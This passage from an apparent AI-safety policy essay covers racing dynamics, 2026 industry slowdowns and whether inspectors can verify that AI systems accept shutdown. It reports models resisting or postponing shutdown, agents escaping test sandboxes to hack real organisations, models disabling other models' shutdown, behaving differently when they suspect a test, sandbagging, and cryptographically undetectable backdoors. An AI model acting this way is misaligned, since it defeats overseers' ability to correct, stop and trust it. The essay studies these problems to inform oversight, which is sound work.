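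In their model, each of N people wants to take some step only if it would do good. Each person estimates the step's true value with an independent random error. If the step is harmful and each person has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would go ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person does is about 50 per cent in a group of four and 82 per cent in a group of ten. The risk rises even though no one is biased or selfish, because the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether the step is taken.

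The unilateralist's curse is a different problem from a race. Racing teams can agree about the danger and still cut corners, because each wants to be the one that succeeds. If they stopped caring who won, they would have no reason to hurry. In the unilateralist's curse, nobody cares who acts, so removing rivalry changes nothing. People who pool their evidence about whether a step is harmful are also less likely to take it by mistake, while racing teams that learn about each other's capabilities may become more reckless. AI developers probably face both problems, since they compete and disagree about the risks.

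The curse weakens the second premise. Self-interest protects everyone only if even the most optimistic developer understands the danger, not just the average one.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can talk first, hold a majority vote, follow existing laws and customs, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, where the true value also follows a bell curve, each person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two people, or above 1 if there are four. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following year.

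Another objection is that people who acted against the majority have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it, and much progress came from people who ignored their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the objection that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential to authority that the curse pushed them in a useful direction. Neither reply settles the historical question. But even if acting alone has usually turned out well, that record is less reassuring when a single mistake could be impossible to undo.

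A more practical difficulty is that the principle restrains only those who accept it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each alter the climate. Four agree to abide by a vote, but the fifth intends to alter the climate whatever the result. A developer who doesn't follow the principle is like the fifth nation.

### Whether deference sells

The third premise has some experimental support. In the *AssistanceZero* study, people building houses preferred the assistant that worked out what they wanted over the one that imitated an expert. Customers dislike repeating themselves, and they have to do so less with an assistant that takes correction.

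In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that responsible practices spread through the industry because they attract people. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. Customers, he adds, sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it is a powerful counterweight to the commercial race to the bottom, which he also considers real.

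The mechanism is plausible, though the evidence is one company's account of its own hiring. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company has to stay near the front to get others to follow, so it encourages them to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in, which could give rivals a false idea of how much it matters.

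Buyers can reward only the behavior they notice, such as whether an assistant understands a request or asks too many questions. They rarely find out how it would respond to a shutdown that interfered with its plans. A fixed-goal system that behaves politely in ordinary use could therefore sell as well as one based on assistance games.

Safety work can also reduce sales. Even Anthropic, the company that argues hardest that safety sells, warned investors of this in the prospectus it issued before listing its shares in November 2026. As the sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes, Anthropic wrote that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. A prospectus is supposed to list everything that might go wrong, so the warning isn't a prediction.

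### How many builders, and how willing

Suppose the hopeful argument is nearly right, and each developer who could build a dangerous fixed-goal system has only a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The formula from the unilateralist's curse applies whatever the developers' motives. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of n developers builds such a system in a year is 1 − 0.98^n. This is 18 per cent for 10 developers and 64 per cent for 50. Over a decade, the chance with 10 developers is 87 per cent.

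A policy could change three inputs to the sum: the number of developers able to build such a system, how willing each is to build it or to be careless enough to build it by accident, and the chance that the system, once built, causes a catastrophe.

| Policy | Able builders | Yearly chance that each builds one | Chance that a built system causes a catastrophe | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
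| None | 50 | 2% | 100% | 64% |
| Fewer able builders | 10 | 2% | 100% | 18% |
| Less willingness | 50 | 0.4% | 100% | 18% |
| Less harm once built | 50 | 2% | 20% | 18% |
| Half of each | 25 | 1% | 50% | 12% |

For small risks, the total depends on the product of the three factors, so dividing any one of them by five has about the same effect. Halving all three reduces the total slightly more. A government therefore doesn't need any single measure to work perfectly. Limits on chips mainly reduce the number of developers able to build such an AI, liability and licensing mainly reduce their willingness to build it, and defences reduce the harm.

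The formula makes a strong assumption that developers fail independently. If they all responded to the same news in the same way, they would fail together, and the chance of at least one failure would be lower than the formula gives. Competition could have the opposite effect if one developer took a shortcut and the others followed.

Developers won't be equally willing to build a dangerous system, and self-interest, pledges and good examples work best on the careful ones. Suppose nine of ten developers each have a 0.5 per cent chance of building such a system in a given year, and the tenth has a 15 per cent chance. The average is about 2 per cent, and the chance that at least one of them builds it is 19 per cent. Making the nine careful developers perfectly safe would reduce that only to 15 per cent, while making the tenth perfectly safe would reduce it to about 4 per cent.

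### An agent told to destroy humanity

In 2023 an anonymous experimenter deliberately gave an AI destructive goals. The system, ChaosGPT, was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model work through a task in steps. The Decoder reported that it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, save files, run code and exchange messages with other GPT agents. Its assigned goals included destroying humanity, dominating the world, causing chaos and becoming immortal.

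It made no progress. According to Futurism, one of its plans was to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about them and then think about how to include them in its long-term strategy.

In the table's terms, the builder was completely willing and the system had almost no capacity for harm. The experimenter needed no training run or special hardware, only another company's model and a written prompt stating the goal. This is evidence against any claim that nobody would give a machine such a goal. It is much weaker evidence of how many people would do so with a system that could succeed, because the experimenter may have treated it as a joke and counted on the system to fail.

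### Holding back under competition

The leading companies provided a more serious test in 2026. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. In September it decided not to release the successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, after the new model did worse in safety tests, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

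Amodei says Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from release between February and June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

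These are real concessions if the companies describe them accurately. A developer that cared only about winning would not have made them, so they support the first two premises. OpenAI went further in an essay of 30 November, described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every leading company should promise the same.

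But the same people say that they can't slow down enough by themselves. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and more than 1,200 had signed within two days. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). They said that no company could step back alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Employees of the competing companies are therefore describing the same equilibrium as Armstrong and colleagues.

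In September Pachocki called for a slowdown on the same day that OpenAI reported 3.1 working days of agent labour for every human working day, as Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, observed. A few days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators get the same sort of access to each company as its employees have.
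2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Governments seek agreement with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not by itself slow anything down. Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

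Anthropic's November pledge gives a rough idea of how much competition reduces caution. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic has pledged to wait 14 days on its own. He calls this an experiment and says the wait may grow, so rivalry doesn't explain the whole difference. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the pledge is hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that dangerous capabilities are six model generations away once AI starts improving itself, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

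The companies also kept releasing products. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released one new model ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI and Google also released new models in November, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the delays affected training runs and some general releases, and smaller research projects at Anthropic continued during its pause.

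Enmity in the model's sense looks high between countries. Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump turned down the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called it a Cold War playbook. Governments that see each other's success as close to a disaster give their developers little reason to be careful.

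In November Pachocki proposed that companies agree on a common ceiling for capability until they can monitor their models better. One of his measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI has promised to keep publishing its own figures. The racing model gives a reason to combine such measurements with a ceiling. A company needs to know how capable its rivals' models are to check whether they are respecting a limit, but without a limit it could use the same knowledge to decide that its rivals are close enough to be worth racing.

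All these promises are about speed. A company could wait six weeks, train a fixed-goal system and still keep its word, because none of the proposals requires a machine to be uncertain about what people want. The promises also depend on someone being able to check them. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, though it accepts that a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who could confirm when a training run started more easily than they could confirm that the resulting model would let people switch it off.

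## Whether an inspector can tell that a system defers

Some developers have already written the kind of rule an inspector would have to enforce. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026. Under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Anthropic's published rules also forbid its models from resisting shutdown.

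Writing a rule down doesn't make a model follow it. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 transcripts it already had from its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and broken into the systems of real organisations.

### Code, behaviour and internal workings

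An inspector could examine a trained network's behaviour, its internal workings, or source code that states a prior and an update rule.

An inspector who has the source code can check for deference mostly by reading and arithmetic. The inspector can look for any goal with a prior of zero, which the machine could never learn. If the block-stacking robot of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac has a prior of 0.3 for shape A, the probability of shape A can't rise above 0.46 after the person's move, so the inspector knows before the robot touches a block that it will build shape B. An inspector could also find Carey's sign error by comparing the reward function with the one the programmers intended. The inspector would still have to confirm that the machine runs this code and no other.

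Behavioural tests can't prove that a system will always defer, though a single refusal proves that it won't. If a system passes n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. After a thousand clean tests, it could still refuse about 3,000 of a million shutdown requests, and even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use. Russell illustrates how much an unusual situation can matter with his group's finding that an average player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by playing in a legal but odd style.

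The weights a network learns in training and the activations it computes as it runs could in principle reveal why it complies. One system might obey an order to stop because it treats the order as evidence about what people want, and another because stopping scored well in training. The two could behave identically in every test and differently afterwards. Reading the difference from the weights would give an inspector the best evidence, but nobody can yet do this reliably.

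### Why there is rarely any code to read

Engineers designed each component of older AI systems and could usually predict what a change would do. Russell explains that in deep learning, training makes quintillions of small adjustments to a circuit with billions or trillions of parameters. Anyone with access can look at the resulting circuit, but how it works is largely impossible to understand.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks assistance games are a good framework, but he doesn't work on them, mainly because training doesn't guarantee a system that reasons as they require. Deep learning, he argues, searches over possible programs for one that scores well in training. The search itself is not intelligent, but the program it finds is. For assistance-style safety, that program would have to keep track of what people might want and narrow the possibilities by watching them. But training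 constrains only what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs behave equally well on those inputs, and only some of them reason this way.

Suppose a developer trains a household assistant in an assistance game, and it learns to stop whenever its owner objects. It may have learned to treat objections as evidence about what she wants. Or it may have learned that carrying on after an objection lowers its score, or that it should stop when it hears the word "stop" in a kitchen. All these programs would get a perfect score in training, but they would behave differently if she objected in writing or from the garage, or if the assistant could tell that it wasn't being scored.

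The argument depends on how people build capable systems. Shah would be keener on assistance games if general AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search. AssistanceZero falls between such systems and chatbots, because its search is ordinary code and its network outputs a prediction of the finished house. An inspector could watch that prediction change when someone removes a block. A chatbot has no such output. One trained in an assistance game might well defer, but the training method doesn't guarantee it, so an inspector would have to test the chatbot itself.

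The same opacity led Russell to say in 2023 that language models "may be forming their own objectives", which nobody could identify. Researchers have since learned to detect some objectives some of the time, and have directly tested whether models accept shutdown.

### Whether current models accept shutdown

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the researchers warned the model that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

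An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction", Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter measure. Anything except immediately running the command that caused the shutdown counted as non-compliance, so a model that paused to save its work failed. The team ran 1,000 episodes of each version:

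- With no advance warning, Gemini complied 7 per cent of the time.
- When the instructions said that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, it did so 84 per cent of the time.
- When they said that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and explained how to comply, it always did.
- It also always complied when told that the system would wipe it and install a newer model.

The clearer instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini too, in 500 episodes each. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown order arrived after they had finished the maths. The team concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction took priority, and that the experiment gave little evidence of a drive to survive. It didn't claim its wording would work everywhere. Models had still sometimes resisted shutdown under Palisade's own clarified instructions, and they did so again when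 the DeepMind team tried those instructions.

A commenter on the post objected that a model that blocks a shutdown to finish its task is following exactly the reasoning that worries people, and that an explicit order only overrides that reasoning in one case. Someone replied that this narrow kind of resistance differs from a general tendency to stay switched on, for which the experiment provides no evidence.

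The absence of a survival drive should not reassure an inspector much, because the coffee robot lacks one too and still disables its off switch. The experiments also don't show that a model that complies does so because it is uncertain about what people want, as a system in an assistance game would. It may be complying because its prompt ranks that instruction highest, and a developer who wanted a fixed-goal system would rank the goal higher.

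Thorstad is cautious for other reasons. The Palisade study used a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. He is right that the study provides little evidence about catastrophes, but there is now much more evidence than this one study.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents working on software. They tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three collections, using six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which would prove that the request came from the authorised operator.

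Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, both standard sets of programming tasks, and in 1.4 per cent of tests on recordings of real developers' sessions. In the recorded sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. Kimi K3, warned that its budget was nearly spent and told to stop, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In 18.5 per cent of the failures in the recorded sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, so not every failure was defiance.

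The results changed when Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, and again when they hid a fake shutdown request in a file that the agent read during its work. These are the figures for Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
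| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A low refusal rate is good evidence of deference only when the model can tell who is asking, because a system that stops for anyone isn't deferring to the person in charge. Gemini stopped for almost anyone, while Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests. An inspector who looked only at the middle column of percentages would still rank Gemini far above Fable 5.

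The tests also leave out the kind of resistance that matters most. An agent that persuaded its operator never to press the switch would get a perfect score. An agent that acquired a goal in training might also get one if the software tasks never brought that goal out.

Some models interfere with the shutdown of others. In experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, reported in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials where the two had worked well together. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models almost stopped committing sabotage to preserve themselves once prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, one of the experimenters, answered that her team's prompts had not stressed it. A clearer prompt may therefore not remove every kind of resistance.

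### When the model knows it is a test

A system that recognises a test can pass it without deferring anywhere else. Suppose inspectors scrap any coffee robot that resists and release any that complies. A robot that knows this will fetch more coffee if it lets them press the switch. It passes every test it recognises, as a deferential robot does, so more tests of the same kind won't help the inspectors tell the two apart.

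Current models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 expressed this suspicion in about 9 per cent of transcripts in one evaluation. It also cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising that they were being observed.

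It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, tests would understate the danger. But the difference could also arise because models grow suspicious in just those scenarios where the right answer is obvious. In one episode, a model concluded that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be correct, then decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

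Disobedience also coincided with suspicion in Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment. In 33 per cent of the episodes in which Gemini didn't comply, it questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. The figure was 89 per cent in the version that warned it to expect a shutdown. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews similarly mixed findings. One team found that making models more aware of tests shifted their behaviour in different directions, and another found small effects at most. A third reported that training on information about evaluations may make models safer even when they never mention a test, so an inspector can't rule out the problem by reading a model's stated reasoning.

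More realistic tests help. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to be a test. Their average estimate was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for tests based on recordings of real developers. Transcripts of genuine use scored 0.81, so these judges could hardly tell the recording-based tests from genuine use. The tested models might be better than the judges at recognizing tests, and developers of more capable models would have to keep supplying fresh recordings.

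### Searching for a planted objective

If behaviour can mislead, an inspector might look for the objective itself. Researchers have practised this in auditing games, where one team plants an objective in a model and others try to find it.

In the first large game, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models' answers, and trained it not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three succeeded. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. A developer with something to hide would presumably not hand over such samples.

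In a later game, auditors looked for models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. The auditors couldn't identify these models from their answers alone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives no detection rate, because only one team played and a team can't repeat a blind game after seeing the solution. Several methods looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

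Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor, because an agent can start afresh each time. They built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or flattery of every user. They planted each behaviour with either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a harsher method. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) before making ten guesses, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

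The auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time by chatting alone and 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many text openings, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format, where its training not to confess had less effect. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did worse, though some helped with the easier models. One of these tools, which breaks activations into features that people can label, found features about AI regulation. The auditor found a hidden bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1.

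The auditor's success depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. Across all tools, its success rate averaged 51 per cent on models trained on documents, with the milder method used to discourage confessing, and 22 per cent on models trained on demonstrations, with the harsher one. On the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Tools could also mislead the auditor, because a model often confessed to faults it didn't have when the researchers adjusted its activations to make it more honest.

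These results show that Russell's remark is no longer quite true. But every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, and the auditor had ten guesses at what it was. A real inspector would have to decide whether there was anything to find, and a false alarm could block a safe product. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that arise more diffusely.

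Even imperfect audits would be worth having. In the earlier example of 50 developers, the yearly chance that at least one builds a dangerous fixed-goal system was 64 per cent. If every developer submitted to an audit that caught and stopped 58 per cent of such systems, the chance that at least one got through would fall to 34 per cent. If the audit caught and stopped only 22 per cent, the chance would fall to 54 per cent. The rate at which audits would catch a capable fixed-goal system is unknown.

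### Backdoors that no inspector can find

Better tools might improve those rates, but cryptography sets a limit. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering its input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays a supplier to train a loan-approval program. The supplier could then sell applicants a tiny change to their details, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

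They prove two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories:

- If secure digital signatures exist, a supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier that an inspector can't detect by querying it. Without the key, no feasible amount of computing will find even one input on which the original and the altered version differ. The result doesn't cover an inspector who reads the model's code or weights.
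- For two simple ways of training a classifier, a supplier can hide a backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The supplier runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The methods are random Fourier features and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, on lattices for the former and on finding hidden structure in random data for the latter, are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

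An assistant also has to classify messages, at least to decide which ones are orders to stop. A developer could give it a backdoor so that it obeyed every order during an inspection but ignored any order containing the trigger. However, nobody has proved the stronger result for large language models. The attack also requires someone to plant the backdoor on purpose, so it is more relevant to a malicious developer than to one in a hurry.

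The remedies are partial. An inspector could train the model a little further, but the signature-based backdoors can survive this. Adding random noise to every input can disable a trigger if the inspector knows how large the trigger might be. The developer could also prove that it ran a standard training algorithm correctly, with random numbers that the inspector supplied or checked. That proof would take considerably more computing than the training, and it works only if computing power is all the developer contributes, but AI companies mostly sell their expertise in training.

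### What no checker can decide

The theory of computation sets another limit. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, calls an agent corrigible if it shuts down on request, doesn't interfere with its switch, builds only successors that do the same, and otherwise pursues its task. He proves that no program can correctly determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has some chance of ever violating these conditions.

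The proof shows that such a checker is impossible. For any program P, one can build an agent that does nothing while P runs and misbehaves if P finishes. A checker that could judge this agent would also reveal whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every P. Nayebi extends the result to oversight schemes in which AI systems help people check other AI systems. These schemes also can't tell for every agent whether it will stay safe forever.

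The theorem applies only to a checker that must handle every possible agent, over unlimited time, without ever being wrong or failing to answer. Particular agents can still be easy to prove safe, just as it is easy to see that many programs finish.

Nayebi also says it remains decidable whether an agent can misbehave within a fixed number of steps, provided that number grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the agent's and environment's description and in the privacy settings. He says a randomised program can check this in reasonable time, with a small chance of error. If the data come through channels that add noise to protect privacy, the inspector needs to learn only "safe" or "unsafe", so a company could keep its weights secret. He thinks this covers tests a few thousand tokens long. An agent that works alone for weeks would have to be checked over far more steps.

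Nayebi defines "safe" as a probability of exactly zero within the horizon, which sampling can't establish. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, an inspector who samples 10,000 runs has about a 99% chance of missing it, and if the failure needs a secret key, the inspector will miss it in practically any number of runs. An inspector who relies on sampling must therefore also assume that any failure is common enough to find.

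### Systems built for inspection

Both limits apply to inspectors who have to accept whatever a developer brings them. A regulator could instead approve only systems built to be checkable. The developer would have to show that its system defers, and a system too opaque to judge would fail. Later proposals go further and include hardware that checks a proof before running a program and laws that forbid agents that testing can't clear.

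Nayebi offers a design of this kind. The agent scores its actions separately for deference, keeping its off switch within reach, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and usefulness. It weights the scores so that no gain in usefulness can outweigh a failure to defer. He proves that if the agent has learned these scores with a small error, its chance of failing is also small. But the one-step version of the proof uses the largest error across all possible situations, and an inspector can measure the error only in situations that somebody has tried. If a network has learned the scores, Shah's objection applies to them as well.

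Systems that an inspector can check may also be less capable, at least for now. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem have a high "safety tax", meaning that they greatly reduce performance. Nayebi himself thinks people are unlikely to restrict the kinds of agent they build, and Russell said in 2023 that the industry was unlikely to give up language models while billions of dollars a month were going into them. A regulator could make every licensed company accept the same loss of performance, which would remove some of the pressure to race.

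None of this helps with a developer who never submits a system for inspection. In the earlier example of nine careful developers and one reckless one, inspecting only the nine would leave most of the risk in place.

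## Computers that run only software proved safe

A developer who avoids inspection is hard to catch, because anyone can copy a program for almost nothing, send it abroad in seconds and publish it anonymously. Advanced chips are easier to control. In his Senate testimony, Russell pointed out that only a few producers make them, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He suggested using that bottleneck to build the check into the hardware, which would examine each program before running it and block any that lacked the required safety properties.

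### A signature or a proof

The simpler version uses digital signatures. An authorised producer computes a signature from the program's bytes with a secret key, and the computer checks the signature with a matching public key. Changing a single byte of the program makes the signature invalid. Many web browsers already run a check like this.

A signature shows who vouched for a program and that nobody has altered it since, but it is no evidence of what the program does. A supplier on the authorised list could sign a network containing one of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described, and every computer would accept it.

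In the other version, the program comes with a proof that it is safe, and the hardware checks the proof. Russell prefers this because it needs no "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities". An unknown programmer with a valid proof would get the same treatment as Microsoft.

Both versions reverse the way computers treat unfamiliar software. Today's machines, which Russell calls type A, run anything unless it is known to be malicious, so a new virus works until somebody identifies it. Type-B machines would run only software known to be safe. He admits that the switch would be "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users", but thinks software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions of their products only for type-B machines.

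### A proof that travels with the program

George Necula, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out the second version in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). He wanted a computer to be able to run a stranger's program without trusting the stranger or slowing the program by checking every step as it ran.

Take a program that fills eight memory cells, numbered 0 to 7, with zeros:

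1. Set i to 0.
2. If i is 8 or more, stop.
3. Write 0 into cell i.
4. Add 1 to i.
5. Go back to line 2.

The computer's owner wants to be sure that this program never writes outside its eight cells, where it could damage another program's data. Proof-carrying code handles the problem like this:

- The owner publishes a safety policy. Here, a program may write to cell i only if i is a whole number from 0 to 7.
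- The programmer attaches a claim to line 2, that i is never negative at that point. A claim that holds every time the program comes round the loop is called a loop invariant.
- The owner's computer works through the program and lists what must be true for it to obey the policy. The list has three items. Zero is not negative, so the claim holds at the start. If i is not negative and is less than 8, it is between 0 and 7, so the write is allowed. And under the same conditions i + 1 is not negative, so the claim still holds on the next round.
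- The programmer supplies a proof of each item, in small steps that each apply a known rule of logic or arithmetic.
- The owner's computer checks every step. If they are all valid, it runs the program at full speed.

If someone changes the 8 in line 2 to a 9, the computer requires a proof that every i from 0 to 8 is between 0 and 7. This is false when i is 8, so no valid proof exists and the computer refuses the program. But if someone changes line 3 to write ones instead of zeros, the old proof still works and the program runs, because the policy covers only where the program writes. If the eight cells held the owner's only copy of something valuable, the approved program would erase it. Every larger version of the idea has the same limit, because the hardware enforces only the policy it has, whether or not that policy covers what people care about.

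### Why checking is cheap and finding is hard

A proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, give the example of a 300-line Python checker for MetaMath, a formal language that can express nearly all of mathematics. The checker's running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

Whoever writes the proof has to search for it. If there are ten possible moves at each step, a 40-step proof is one of 10^40 candidates, while the checker reads only 40 lines. Splitting the proof into parts makes the search much smaller. With two possible moves per step, there are about a trillion candidates for a 40-step proof, but only about two million for two separate 20-step proofs. But somebody has to guess the halfway point. In the memory example, this was the claim that i is never negative. Such a claim is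 easy to spot in a five-line program, but finding them is much of the work in a large one.

Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years.

AI is making this kind of work much easier. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, describes "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI system writes both the program and the proof that it meets the specification. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 such tasks, Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, found that off-the-shelf language models succeeded 82 per cent of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in a version of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Nobody needs to trust the model that wrote the proof, because a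 proof checker rejects wrong proofs.

Nayebi's limit on checkers doesn't rule this out either, because a type-B machine doesn't have to determine whether every possible agent is safe. It refuses to run any program that comes without a valid safety proof, including safe programs whose developers couldn't find one.

### From memory cells to bioweapons

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea far beyond memory. Their term "provably compliant system" covers any software, hardware or social institution that provably meets a formal specification. Provably compliant hardware might be a graphics processor (GPU) that can run only proof-carrying code. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks a rule before allowing a physical action, such as a drone taking off. A "meta-contract" controls who may change those rules, for instance by requiring a vote.

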